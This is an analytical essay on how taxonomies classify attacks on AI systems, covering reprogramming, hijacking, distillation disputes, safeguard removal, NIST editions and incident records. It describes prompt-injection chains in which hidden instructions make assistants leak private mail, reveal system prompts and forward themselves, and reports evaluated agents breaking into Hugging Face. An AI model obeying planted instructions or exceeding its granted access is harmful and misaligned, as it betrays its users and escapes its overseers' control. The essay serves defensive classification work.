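Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made image classifiers perform tasks they weren't trained for. They placed a small picture in the middle of a larger image and filled the rest with a computed pattern, which they called a program. They also decided in advance what the model's labels would mean, so when a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object answered "white shark", for example, they read this as "three squares". The same pattern works for every picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answers beforehand.

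They tested this on six classifiers whose parameters they could see. Each task had ten possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Task | Lowest accuracy among the six | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Reading digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs | 58.6% | 69.1% |

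Reprogramming mostly failed on untrained networks, whose parameters were random. Five of the six classified between 10% and 45% of the digits correctly, although the sixth reached 93%. The attacker therefore probably uses something the model learned in training, as well as the owner's computing power.

Under a literal reading of NIST's definition, adversarial reprogramming is an integrity violation, because the classifier misperforms against its intended objectives and its output serves the attacker. Yet no user receives a wrong answer. Classing it as evasion would also suggest the wrong defence. Adversarial training is a standard protection against evasion, but one classifier's accuracy on the attacker's digits was 97.52% with it and 97.53% without it. Elsayed and colleagues think this may be partly because a program can change an image far more than the small alterations that adversarial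 training prepares a model for. Reprogramming is also a poor match for energy-latency attacks. Both consume an operator's resources, but a reprogrammed query uses no more than any other query.

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, achieved a similar result through poisoning. Their attacker disguises examples of a new task as ordinary training data, waits for the owner to train the model and then sends it disguised inputs. Hijacked models classified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy and lost less than 1% on their original tasks. Accuracy was lower on harder tasks, at 58.6% for small photographs and 73.7% for faces, again with little loss on the original task. The new task could have no more labels than the original one. *CAMH* (2024) presents a version without that limit.

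Salem's group names two harms of hijacking. One is parasitic computing, in which the attacker uses a free public model instead of paying to host one. Hosting a model with Google in Europe cost $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, or about $960 to $21,400 a year. The other is a loss of accountability. If someone hijacks a harmless image classifier to sort people by sexuality, the owner may be blamed for running an unethical service. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's accountability objective includes assigning responsibility, and hijacking is a better example of an attack on that objective than deleting logs.

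Taxonomies already have names for the methods used in hijacking, but not for the attacker's goal. Hijacking fits the usual definition of a backdoor if the disguise counts as the trigger, while Salem and colleagues treat backdoors as a special case of hijacking. NIST's misuse enablement comes close to naming the goal, but it belongs to the generative taxonomy and covers people who bypass technical restrictions, which an ordinary image classifier may not have. A broader goal, "unauthorized use", would cover both halves of NIST's taxonomy.

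Whether reprogramming a model counts as hijacking would depend entirely on what the owner allows. A customer who pays the normal price to read digits through a photo classifier isn't stealing computing power, and the owner may not mind. Reprogramming also has legitimate uses. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) cites research in which it worked through queries alone and outperformed fine-tuning when data were scarce, and *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) mentions image models that classify DNA sequences. A biologist who does this with her own copy of a model isn't attacking anyone. Hijacking would still be worth adding as a category, because an owner who looks only for wrong answers and outages would otherwise have no reason to look for it.

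### Copying a model as a goal and as a step

Someone who extracts a model may want the copy for its own sake or to practise evasion on it. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that researchers measure the success of a copy differently depending on its purpose.

| Measure | What it counts | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inputs that the copy classifies correctly | A competitor who wants a working product |
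| Fidelity | Inputs on which the copy and the original agree, including when both are wrong | Someone who wants to reproduce the original's behaviour |
| Transferability | Adversarial examples for the copy that also fool the original | Someone preparing evasion |

A copy of a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the original and the copy each classify 90 of 100 images correctly but make mistakes on different images, both have an accuracy of 90%, but they agree on only 80 images, so the copy's fidelity is 80%. Many papers on evasion report only transferability, so Oliynyk's group left those papers out of its comparison of model stealing attacks.

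Model extraction can reasonably be listed under several categories, but integrity should not be one of them, because copying a model does not make it give wrong answers. A taxonomy should record the immediate result (a copy) and the later use (a rival product or evasion) in separate fields. The second field will often stay blank, because the model's owner sees the queries but may never learn how the answers were used.

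The later use has become the main subject of dispute in 2026. Developers make smaller models by distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Several American companies say competitors have distilled their models without permission, using accounts rather than breaking in.

| Company making the claim | Whom it accuses | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Unnamed operators of one campaign | Over 100,000 prompts |
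| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | A core group that it links to Moonshot AI | Over 15,000 users who sent similar prompts |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the three campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that in the campaign against OpenAI, more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 suspicious requests over two days, or about four per user. Individual prompts can also look harmless. Anthropic's example asks for a careful data analysis, and the company says it recognizes an attack only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts.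 A taxonomy that classifies single queries would label each of these queries as ordinary use.

The evidence comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that no independently published logs or training data have confirmed the latest allegations, and that Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation in the past.

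### Theft, breach of terms or normal use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls the practice a form of intellectual property theft. Developers spend a great deal on their models, and a competitor who trains on those models' answers gets some of the benefit for much less. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

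The argument is strongest when the competitor obtains something the service withholds. Some companies hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps or show only a summary of them. The campaign against Google pressed Gemini to write out its full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated interactions with the models to draw out protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

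There are good objections to calling everything else "theft". The developer still has its model, the service supplied the answers on request, and developers trained their models partly on other people's writing, often without asking. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's label "a somewhat loaded position".

Breach of terms is easier to establish because it doesn't require deciding who owns a model's answers. OpenAI's agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes purchases of third parties' conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. A buyer may have no account and send no queries, so NIST's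 query access capability doesn't apply to the buyer either.

The companies' own statements support treating distillation as normal use. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and Google sells tools for it. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report on NDTV, says distillation isn't illegal and that Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, quotes a House committee's 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek very likely used "unlawful" distillation. The report and the committee can both be right if the unlawful part was how a company got access. Normal customers don't usually need thousands of accounts opened under false details, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

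How the competitor got access and whether the service had offered the information to its customers therefore matter more than whether the method is called "distillation."

| Case | Most defensible description |
|---|---|
| A customer distils answers in a way the agreement allows | Normal use |
| A competitor with a genuine account trains a rival on visible answers | Breach of terms |
| A competitor does the same through thousands of false accounts | Breach of terms, with deception to get access |
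| A competitor makes the model reveal hidden reasoning | Breach of confidentiality, the best case for "theft" |
| A company buys conversations from users | Depends on what the users had agreed to |

Oliynyk and colleagues call model stealing an attack on confidentiality, but Google says that such attacks don't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. Google is describing the risk to average users, whose data stays private, while Oliynyk and colleagues mean the developer's secrets. Recording whose secret is at stake removes the conflict, but it doesn't settle whether a given campaign was theft. That depends on law and on facts that the companies have not published.

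### Attackers who own the target

Further training can weaken or remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Someone who does this to a downloaded copy is modifying a system they operate themselves. The attack is easy to classify on every axis except the goal. The attacker has white-box knowledge, controls the model, and acts in a training stage after release. The goal is hard to classify because no one else's system has lost a security property.

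The lack of another operator also rules out most defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend four defences against people who supply training data or model updates: safety tests after each change, scans of add-on weights, signed updates and restricted fine-tuning services. All four depend on someone other than the attacker controlling the training or deciding which version to run. They can work when the attacker is a customer who uploads examples to a company's fine-tuning service. NIST puts this attack in the same capability category as changing a published copy of a model.

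An extra field for who controls the target would separate these two situations. Analysts would rarely use it, because the entry would be "someone else" for nearly every other attack, but the exception would show developers that prevention has to happen before release. NIST's choice of misuse as the goal also makes sense, because the people at risk are outsiders.

Training a model to stop refusing requests may not count as an attack. Suppose a hospital trains a downloaded model to stop refusing questions about lethal drug doses, because its pharmacists need the answers. Someone planning to poison a person could train the model in the same way. Under Howard and Longstaff's definition, the system's owner decides what is authorized, so neither the hospital nor the poisoner would be attacking the model. A list of harms handles this case better because it can include what the poisoner later does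 with the answers.

Distillation may also produce a model without safeguards, even if no one removes them. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no test results to support it, but a model trained only on useful answers would have few refusals to imitate.

### Attacks that pass from step to step

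Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of a poisoned document that uses unusual characters to hide its instructions. When a model retrieves the document, the instructions make it reveal its system prompt and call a tool that has too many permissions. The names "poisoning", "evasion", "prompt leakage" and "tool misuse" each describe part of this attack.

An email that spreads from one assistant to another is harder to record, because each step may have a different victim.

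| Step | What makes it possible | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions | The assistant reads incoming mail | Nothing yet |
| The assistant follows the instructions | The model can't tell them from the user's | Integrity |
| The assistant sends private mail to the stranger | Access to the mailbox | The user's privacy |
| The assistant forwards the email to contacts | Permission to send mail | The contacts' trust in the user, and then the integrity of their assistants |

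The memory-poisoning attack had reported success rates of over 95% for planting a false entry and over 70% for its final aim on most datasets. If both rates cover the same attempts, roughly a quarter of the successfully planted entries did not achieve that aim (1 − 70/95 ≈ 26%). The two steps need to be recorded separately because a record of the final aim alone would miss these entries, which may still be in the agent's memory. The figures concern one agent's memory, so they don't show how often an attack would spread between users.

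Small changes in a model's failure rate matter more when an attack spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each affected assistant forwards the email to six people who use a similar assistant. If a new assistant obeys the email 10% of the time, each affected assistant leads to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 others, and one initial victim leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 victims, including the first. If it obeys 25% of the time, each affected assistant leads to 1.5 others, and the number keeps growing until the email runs out of new contacts or someone stops it.

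A category called "worm" would record the spreading but not the leak. A yes-or-no field for whether an attack passes itself on is easy to add alongside the goals. Listing every step gives the most information but inflates counts. An email that goes through 50 mailboxes, with an injection, a leak and a forwarding in each, produces 150 entries. Howard and Longstaff's arrangement, in which one incident contains many attacks, keeps the detail and still lets analysts count the email once.

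### Which problems better axes would solve

When an attack fits several categories, the taxonomy is at fault if a clearer question about the attack would have a single answer. The plainest example is privacy poisoning, which fits both integrity and privacy only because people use the word "poisoning" for both a method and its usual purpose. A taxonomy with separate axes for method and purpose puts it in a single cell.

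The axes also make reprogramming and hijacking hard to classify, because the list of goals for predictive AI did not include theirs. Adding "unauthorized use" would cover them, though attackers may later find another goal that the list lacks. Removing safeguards from an open-weight model seems impossible to classify because most taxonomies assume that the attacker and the system's owner are different people. A field for who controls the target makes that assumption explicit, and whether the act counts as an attack then depends on how the taxonomy defines "attack."

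Better taxonomy fields can resolve only some of the ambiguity in classifying model extraction. They can separate the copy from its later use, and the developer's secrets from the users'. But an attacker can use the same copy for both a rival product and an evasion attack, and may not have chosen between them yet. The disagreement over theft does not come from the taxonomies' axes.

Attack chains fit several categories because the attackers do several things. An email that takes over an assistant, leaks private mail and forwards itself causes three separate events, and a defender may be able to stop any one of them. Any set of axes that combined these events into one would drop information the defender needs.

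## What the choice of axes brings into view and what it hides

Landwehr and colleagues argued in 1994 that a taxonomy fixes which facts people record and which differences count. If so, the choice of axes steers researchers toward attacks that fit the categories and leads defenders to prepare for the attacks listed. Taxonomies may instead follow research, because the people who compile them sort attacks that others have already published. Either way, the categories will match the papers, so one edition of one taxonomy can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would come from how a taxonomy has changed, and from comparing the literature with something outside it, such as how companies use models and what goes wrong with them.

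### What each NIST edition lacked

NIST has revised its taxonomy several times, and each revision shows what the earlier version lacked.

| Version | What it contained | What a later version supplied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 draft | Attacks sorted by target, technique and knowledge, with separate dimensions for defences and consequences | Attacker goals as an axis, generative AI |
| January 2024 | Goals, capabilities, knowledge and lifecycle stage, with a class of attacks called "abuse" | A broader misuse class, an index, a section on agents |
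| March 2025 | "Misuse" in place of "abuse", and separate supply chain passages on poisoned data and poisoned models | An index of attacks on agents |
| November 2026 draft | The agent index, and "SI" where earlier versions wrote "AI" | Open for comment until 18 December 2026 |

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) compiled the first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, from more than a dozen survey papers found through keyword searches. They picked out the themes and terms that appeared most often. They noted that the surveys overlapped a good deal and often cited the same sources, so an attack the surveys ignored had little chance of getting into the draft.

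Later editions also relied on published work. The January 2024 edition was based on a survey of the literature, according to its abstract. NIST says the 2025 edition covers "the most widely studied and effective attacks". That year, NIST also restructured the generative AI section to reflect recent developments and how businesses were using the technology. Vassilev told SC Media that his group renamed "abuse" to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. For the 2026 draft, NIST says it also drew on conversations with experts and its own research, in addition to the literature review.

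This is good evidence that NIST's taxonomy follows research. The timing fits too, since MITRE added techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS 14 months before NIST's draft agent index appeared. But the taxonomy could still influence research after publication. One could test this by comparing the growth in papers on attacks that NIST listed with the growth in papers on similar attacks that it left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on a listed attack grew from 20 a year to 60, while papers on an unlisted one grew from 20 to 50. The listing could then explain about 10 of the 40 extra papers a year. Even that estimate would probably be too high, because NIST chooses attacks that researchers already study widely, and papers on the listed attack may have been growing faster anyway.

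Earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether a taxonomy influences what researchers work on. The 2011 grid by Huang's group had a cell for poisoning that exposes private records, but the category evidently didn't attract much work, since 11 years passed before Tramèr's group demonstrated such attacks. Suya's group, however, built a new attack for a setting where its own survey had found almost none. A grid may influence people who draw it up and then look for its gaps much more than people who merely cite it.

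Revisions can also lose information. The 2019 draft recorded consequences separately from the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues reasoned that consequences depend on the defences as well as the attack, and may not be what the attacker wanted. Suppose someone trying to copy a model sends so many queries that the service crashes before the copy is any good. Classified by goal, this is a privacy attack, although the owner lost only availability. Analysts using the goal axis in later editions have no separate place to record the outage.

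Besides adding the agent index, the November 2026 draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", but its abstract names essentially the same axes as the 2024 one. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the new term to an executive order that tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the change isn't a technical distinction. Anyone matching entries across editions by keyword will have to treat the two terms as equivalent.

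### What outsiders can reach in practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access that companies give. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work on AI systems in industry answered an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. Each described one project and reported whether outsiders could reach its training data, inputs, outputs and model. Grosse's group then compared the answers with published reviews of six kinds of attack.

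All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but not equally often. About 35% of participants described a system open to black-box evasion, in which an outsider can submit inputs and see the results. Only 4.1% described one open to white-box evasion, which also requires access to the model. The knowledge axis lists white-box and black-box side by side, which hides this difference.

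Poisoning research made generous assumptions about how much training data an attacker can alter. Of 16 poisoning papers in one review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Fewer than 11% of participants took 10–30% of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 20% took less than 10%, and 30% took none. Even these shares are upper limits on what an attacker could alter, since one would rarely control everything a company gets from public sources. But Souly's group poisoned a language model with only 250 documents, so a small public share doesn't make a company safe.

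The assumptions about queries were off in a different way.

| Queries an outsider may send | Participants | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
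| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the middle of the range, while companies mostly allow very few queries or any number. That is a fair description of the table, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a service that allows a million. Adding up the rows from the bottom gives the share of participants' systems that an attack could reach:

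- about 17% if it needs 100,000 queries;
- about 24% if it needs 1,000;
- about 29% if it needs 100;
- up to 44% if it needs only a handful.

Reducing the queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 therefore adds only 12 percentage points, while reducing them from 100 to a few could add 15 more. NIST's category "query access" covers every row of the table except the one for no queries, so it can't show why the second reduction matters.

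Two common situations fit the usual capabilities poorly, and a list that offered only "query access" would miss both. In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but couldn't submit inputs, as might happen when a news site publishes a model's forecasts. Most attacks that copy models depend on choosing the queries, and Grosse's group found little work on attackers who can only observe outputs. Another 7.4% of participants let outsiders submit inputs without seeing any output. NIST's testing data control describes this attacker reasonably well, since it doesn't require the attacker to see outputs.

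Categories also hide how hard the attacker has to try. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, give an example from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The testers put people's email addresses into the input of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and measured how often it disclosed them. It never did when simply asked, but it did 51% of the time after one example of a model disclosing such data and 84% of the time after three. All of these requests belong in the same cell, because they have the same goal and need only query access. Reporting only the average rate of 45% would hide the rise from 0% to 51% after a single example.

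The survey also provides a rough test of whether ideas about AI security influence defenders. Grosse's group tested whether seven characteristics, including knowledge of AI security, were related to eight features of each project, such as access to the model and the number of queries allowed. Knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to any of the eight. People who knew more about AI in general, and companies with more experience of it, took less data from public sources. If attack taxonomies strongly influenced practice, one might expect people who know AI security to give outsiders less access.

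This evidence is weak, though. Grosse and colleagues made 56 comparisons, so they required a significance level of 0.05 / 56 ≈ 0.0009. With about 200 complete answers, only correlations of roughly 0.23 or more in size would pass, so the study would miss a modest effect. Knowing about AI security also isn't the same as using a taxonomy. The participants were volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, and could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about. The study excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about language model applications.

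Some mismatches have started to close. Among the participants, 48% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, while 12 of 32 backdoor papers (37.5%) studied that case. NIST's March 2025 edition gave poisoned models a separate supply chain passage, which suits companies that fine-tune such models better than a taxonomy that assumes the victim trains a model from scratch.

### What incident records contain

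Public incident records contain a different mix of problems. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes nine categories and uses them to classify 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. The cases date from 30 May to 17 November 2025.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
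| Misuse, such as deepfakes, disinformation and jailbreaks | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs, such as invented facts | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six, including poisoning, privacy and adversarial inputs | 9 | 7% |

Misuse and unreliable outputs thus made up 88% of the cases. Huwyler defines unreliable outputs as errors that occur without outside manipulation, so those 36 incidents don't belong in a taxonomy of attacks. Many misuse cases may not either. NIST's definition of misuse requires bypassing a restriction, and someone who makes a deepfake with a tool that permits it hasn't bypassed one. The remaining nine incidents cover bias, drift (the loss of accuracy as the world changes) and the categories that take up most of a typical attack taxonomy.

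These figures don't measure how common each problem is. Huwyler thinks the counts for bias and drift are low because companies often keep such failures to themselves. Attacks that the victim never notices, such as membership inference, are probably undercounted too. A deepfake of a politician is more likely to be counted because it is made for the public to see.

The classification also needs checking. Huwyler was testing his own scheme and does not report that anyone else classified the cases. Another passage of the paper conflicts with the table, giving the period as 2019 to 2025 and naming unreliable outputs and biases as the most common categories. It is believable that most reported incidents are not the attacks that researchers study, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

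He also reports that all 133 incidents fitted the taxonomy. When none of n cases fails to fit, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate of misfits below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 3/133 ≈ 2.3%. This bound applies only to future incidents like those in the database. Categories this broad also make a complete fit easy to achieve. "Misuse", for example, includes both a stranger's prompt injection against an assistant and an employee's unapproved use of a chatbot, which need quite different responses.

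### An attack with no human adversary

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI and METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published reports on the break-in in August. If no person told the agents to break in, most of the axes are hard to apply.

| Axis | Where the break-in goes |
|---|---|
| Goal | At Hugging Face, it depends on what the agents read or changed. For OpenAI's own system, no goal fits, because nobody attacked it |
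| Knowledge | White-box and black-box describe what someone knows about a model. The relevant knowledge here was about Hugging Face's computers |
| Capability | The tools and network connections available to the agents, which NIST's generative list doesn't include |
| Lifecycle stage | Evaluation for the agents, ordinary operation for Hugging Face |
| Role | None of user, content author, operator, supplier or insider. An insider is closest, since the agents ran on OpenAI's systems with access that OpenAI had given them |
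| Unit of analysis | The whole system, since the agents' access mattered as much as their outputs |

The difficulty comes from the taxonomies' shared assumption that the AI system is the target. Tabassi and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption in their draft, which describes attackers as adversaries with malevolent intentions and excludes unintentional causes such as design flaws. NIST's 2026 draft covers attacks on agents, according to the announcement. By that description, it would still exclude an attack by agents on an ordinary company.

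The incident guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 changes this assumption. National Law Review explains that a system or its information is the target of a conventional cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of what the agencies call a control incident. An incident can be both. If nobody instructed the agents, the break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. The agencies' other examples of control incidents include unauthorized payments, unauthorized messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. They also define near-misses as events that did no damage but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

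Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces a second version of the framework by Chang and colleagues. The new version adds an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures," with three techniques and eight subtechniques, where analysts can classify an agent's unauthorized actions. The category doesn't fit well in a list of attacker objectives, since an agent may exceed its instructions without any attacker involved.

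A simpler change would be to add two fields to every record, the source of the harmful action and its target. In an ordinary evasion attack, the source is a person and the target is a model. In the Hugging Face case, the agents are the source and another company's computers are the target. A worm that spreads through email assistants starts with a person, but in every later step one assistant is the source and another is the target. The MIT repository already separates human from AI causes, but many lists of attacks don't.

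The source field needs "unknown" as a possible value. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring may not capture prompt injections or unauthorized actions by agents. AI systems can also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They might never learn whether an agent followed a planted instruction or departed from its task on its own. Unlike the "other" categories that Howard and Longstaff disliked, "unknown" marks missing evidence about the case, and investigators may replace it if they find a log.

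### Checking a taxonomy for gaps

Comparing a taxonomy with someone else's list can reveal missing categories, but only if the comparison starts from the other list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing company Eticas, first marked which of 18 outside frameworks covered each of their own categories. That map can't reveal a category that Eticas lacks, because it has rows only for the categories Eticas already has.

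They then worked in the opposite direction, looking in their own taxonomy for each of the 12 risk areas in NIST AI 600-1. Seven had direct counterparts, four had partial ones, and intellectual property had none. Their taxonomy covers leaks of confidential information, which they could have stretched into a match, but they reported the gap because they judged that telling users to consult another framework is more useful than a weak match that fails under scrutiny.

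They picked NIST's list partly because it is short, self-contained and independent of Eticas. But the comparison can reveal a missing category only if NIST's list covers it. NIST AI 600-1 dates from July 2024 and has no area that Eticas could match to its own category for agents. If Eticas had lacked that category, the comparison wouldn't have shown the gap. Two lists compiled from the same literature will tend to have the same gaps, so it also helps to check against incident records or company surveys.

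The same check works on NIST's attack taxonomy. Of Huwyler's nine categories, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, supply chain and theft of intellectual property have direct counterparts in the 2025 edition, and misuse has a partial one. Bias, unreliable outputs and drift have none, and by Huwyler's count at least 36 of the 133 incidents fall into these three categories. NIST deliberately left them out because they need no attacker, but a company that uses the taxonomy as its only checklist would still overlook them.

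Showing gaps in test coverage also helps. Eticas lists several ways personal data can leak, including one in which one customer's data reaches another customer. It has no test for that mechanism yet but keeps the entry with an empty slot, so an auditor can see that the problem is known but untested.

Another check is to sort real incidents into the taxonomy's categories and record every case that fits badly. The people sorting should choose the incidents before they see the categories, or they may pick cases that fit. They should also count incidents that fit no category, which suggest a gap, separately from incidents that fit several, which suggest an overlap.

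Neither check shows whether different people would classify a case the same way. Cisco's experience suggests they often wouldn't. The first version of its framework had separate objectives for jailbreaking and for goal hijacking, which covered prompt injection. The second version merges them because the distinction was hard to apply. Cisco expects five researchers to disagree on the hardest cases. If they split three to two, only four of the ten pairs would agree.

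That expectation is easy to test. Two people classify the same incidents independently, and someone works out how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because people who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people agree on 80% of incidents. If they both use Huwyler's categories in the proportions he found, they would agree by chance about 45% of the time, so κ is about 0.64. If they used all nine categories equally often, chance agreement would be 11% and κ about 0.78. The same 80% is therefore less impressive for a scheme in which most cases are misuse.

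The pairs should work from the original reports without discussing cases first. They may settle their disagreements later, as Leung's coders did, but the published agreement rate should be the one from before that discussion, since afterwards everyone agrees. It should also be broken down by category, because two people could agree on nearly every deepfake and still disagree on half the prompt injections.

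Merging categories can raise raw agreement between raters but never lower it, and a taxonomy with a single category would score 100%. Cisco's merger probably makes filing more consistent, but it hides who attacked whom unless the author and the victim have their own fields. Raters usually agree more easily on those than on the name of the attack. If the true rate of agreement is near 80%, a first test of such a form needs only about 60 incidents to estimate it to within ten percentage points.
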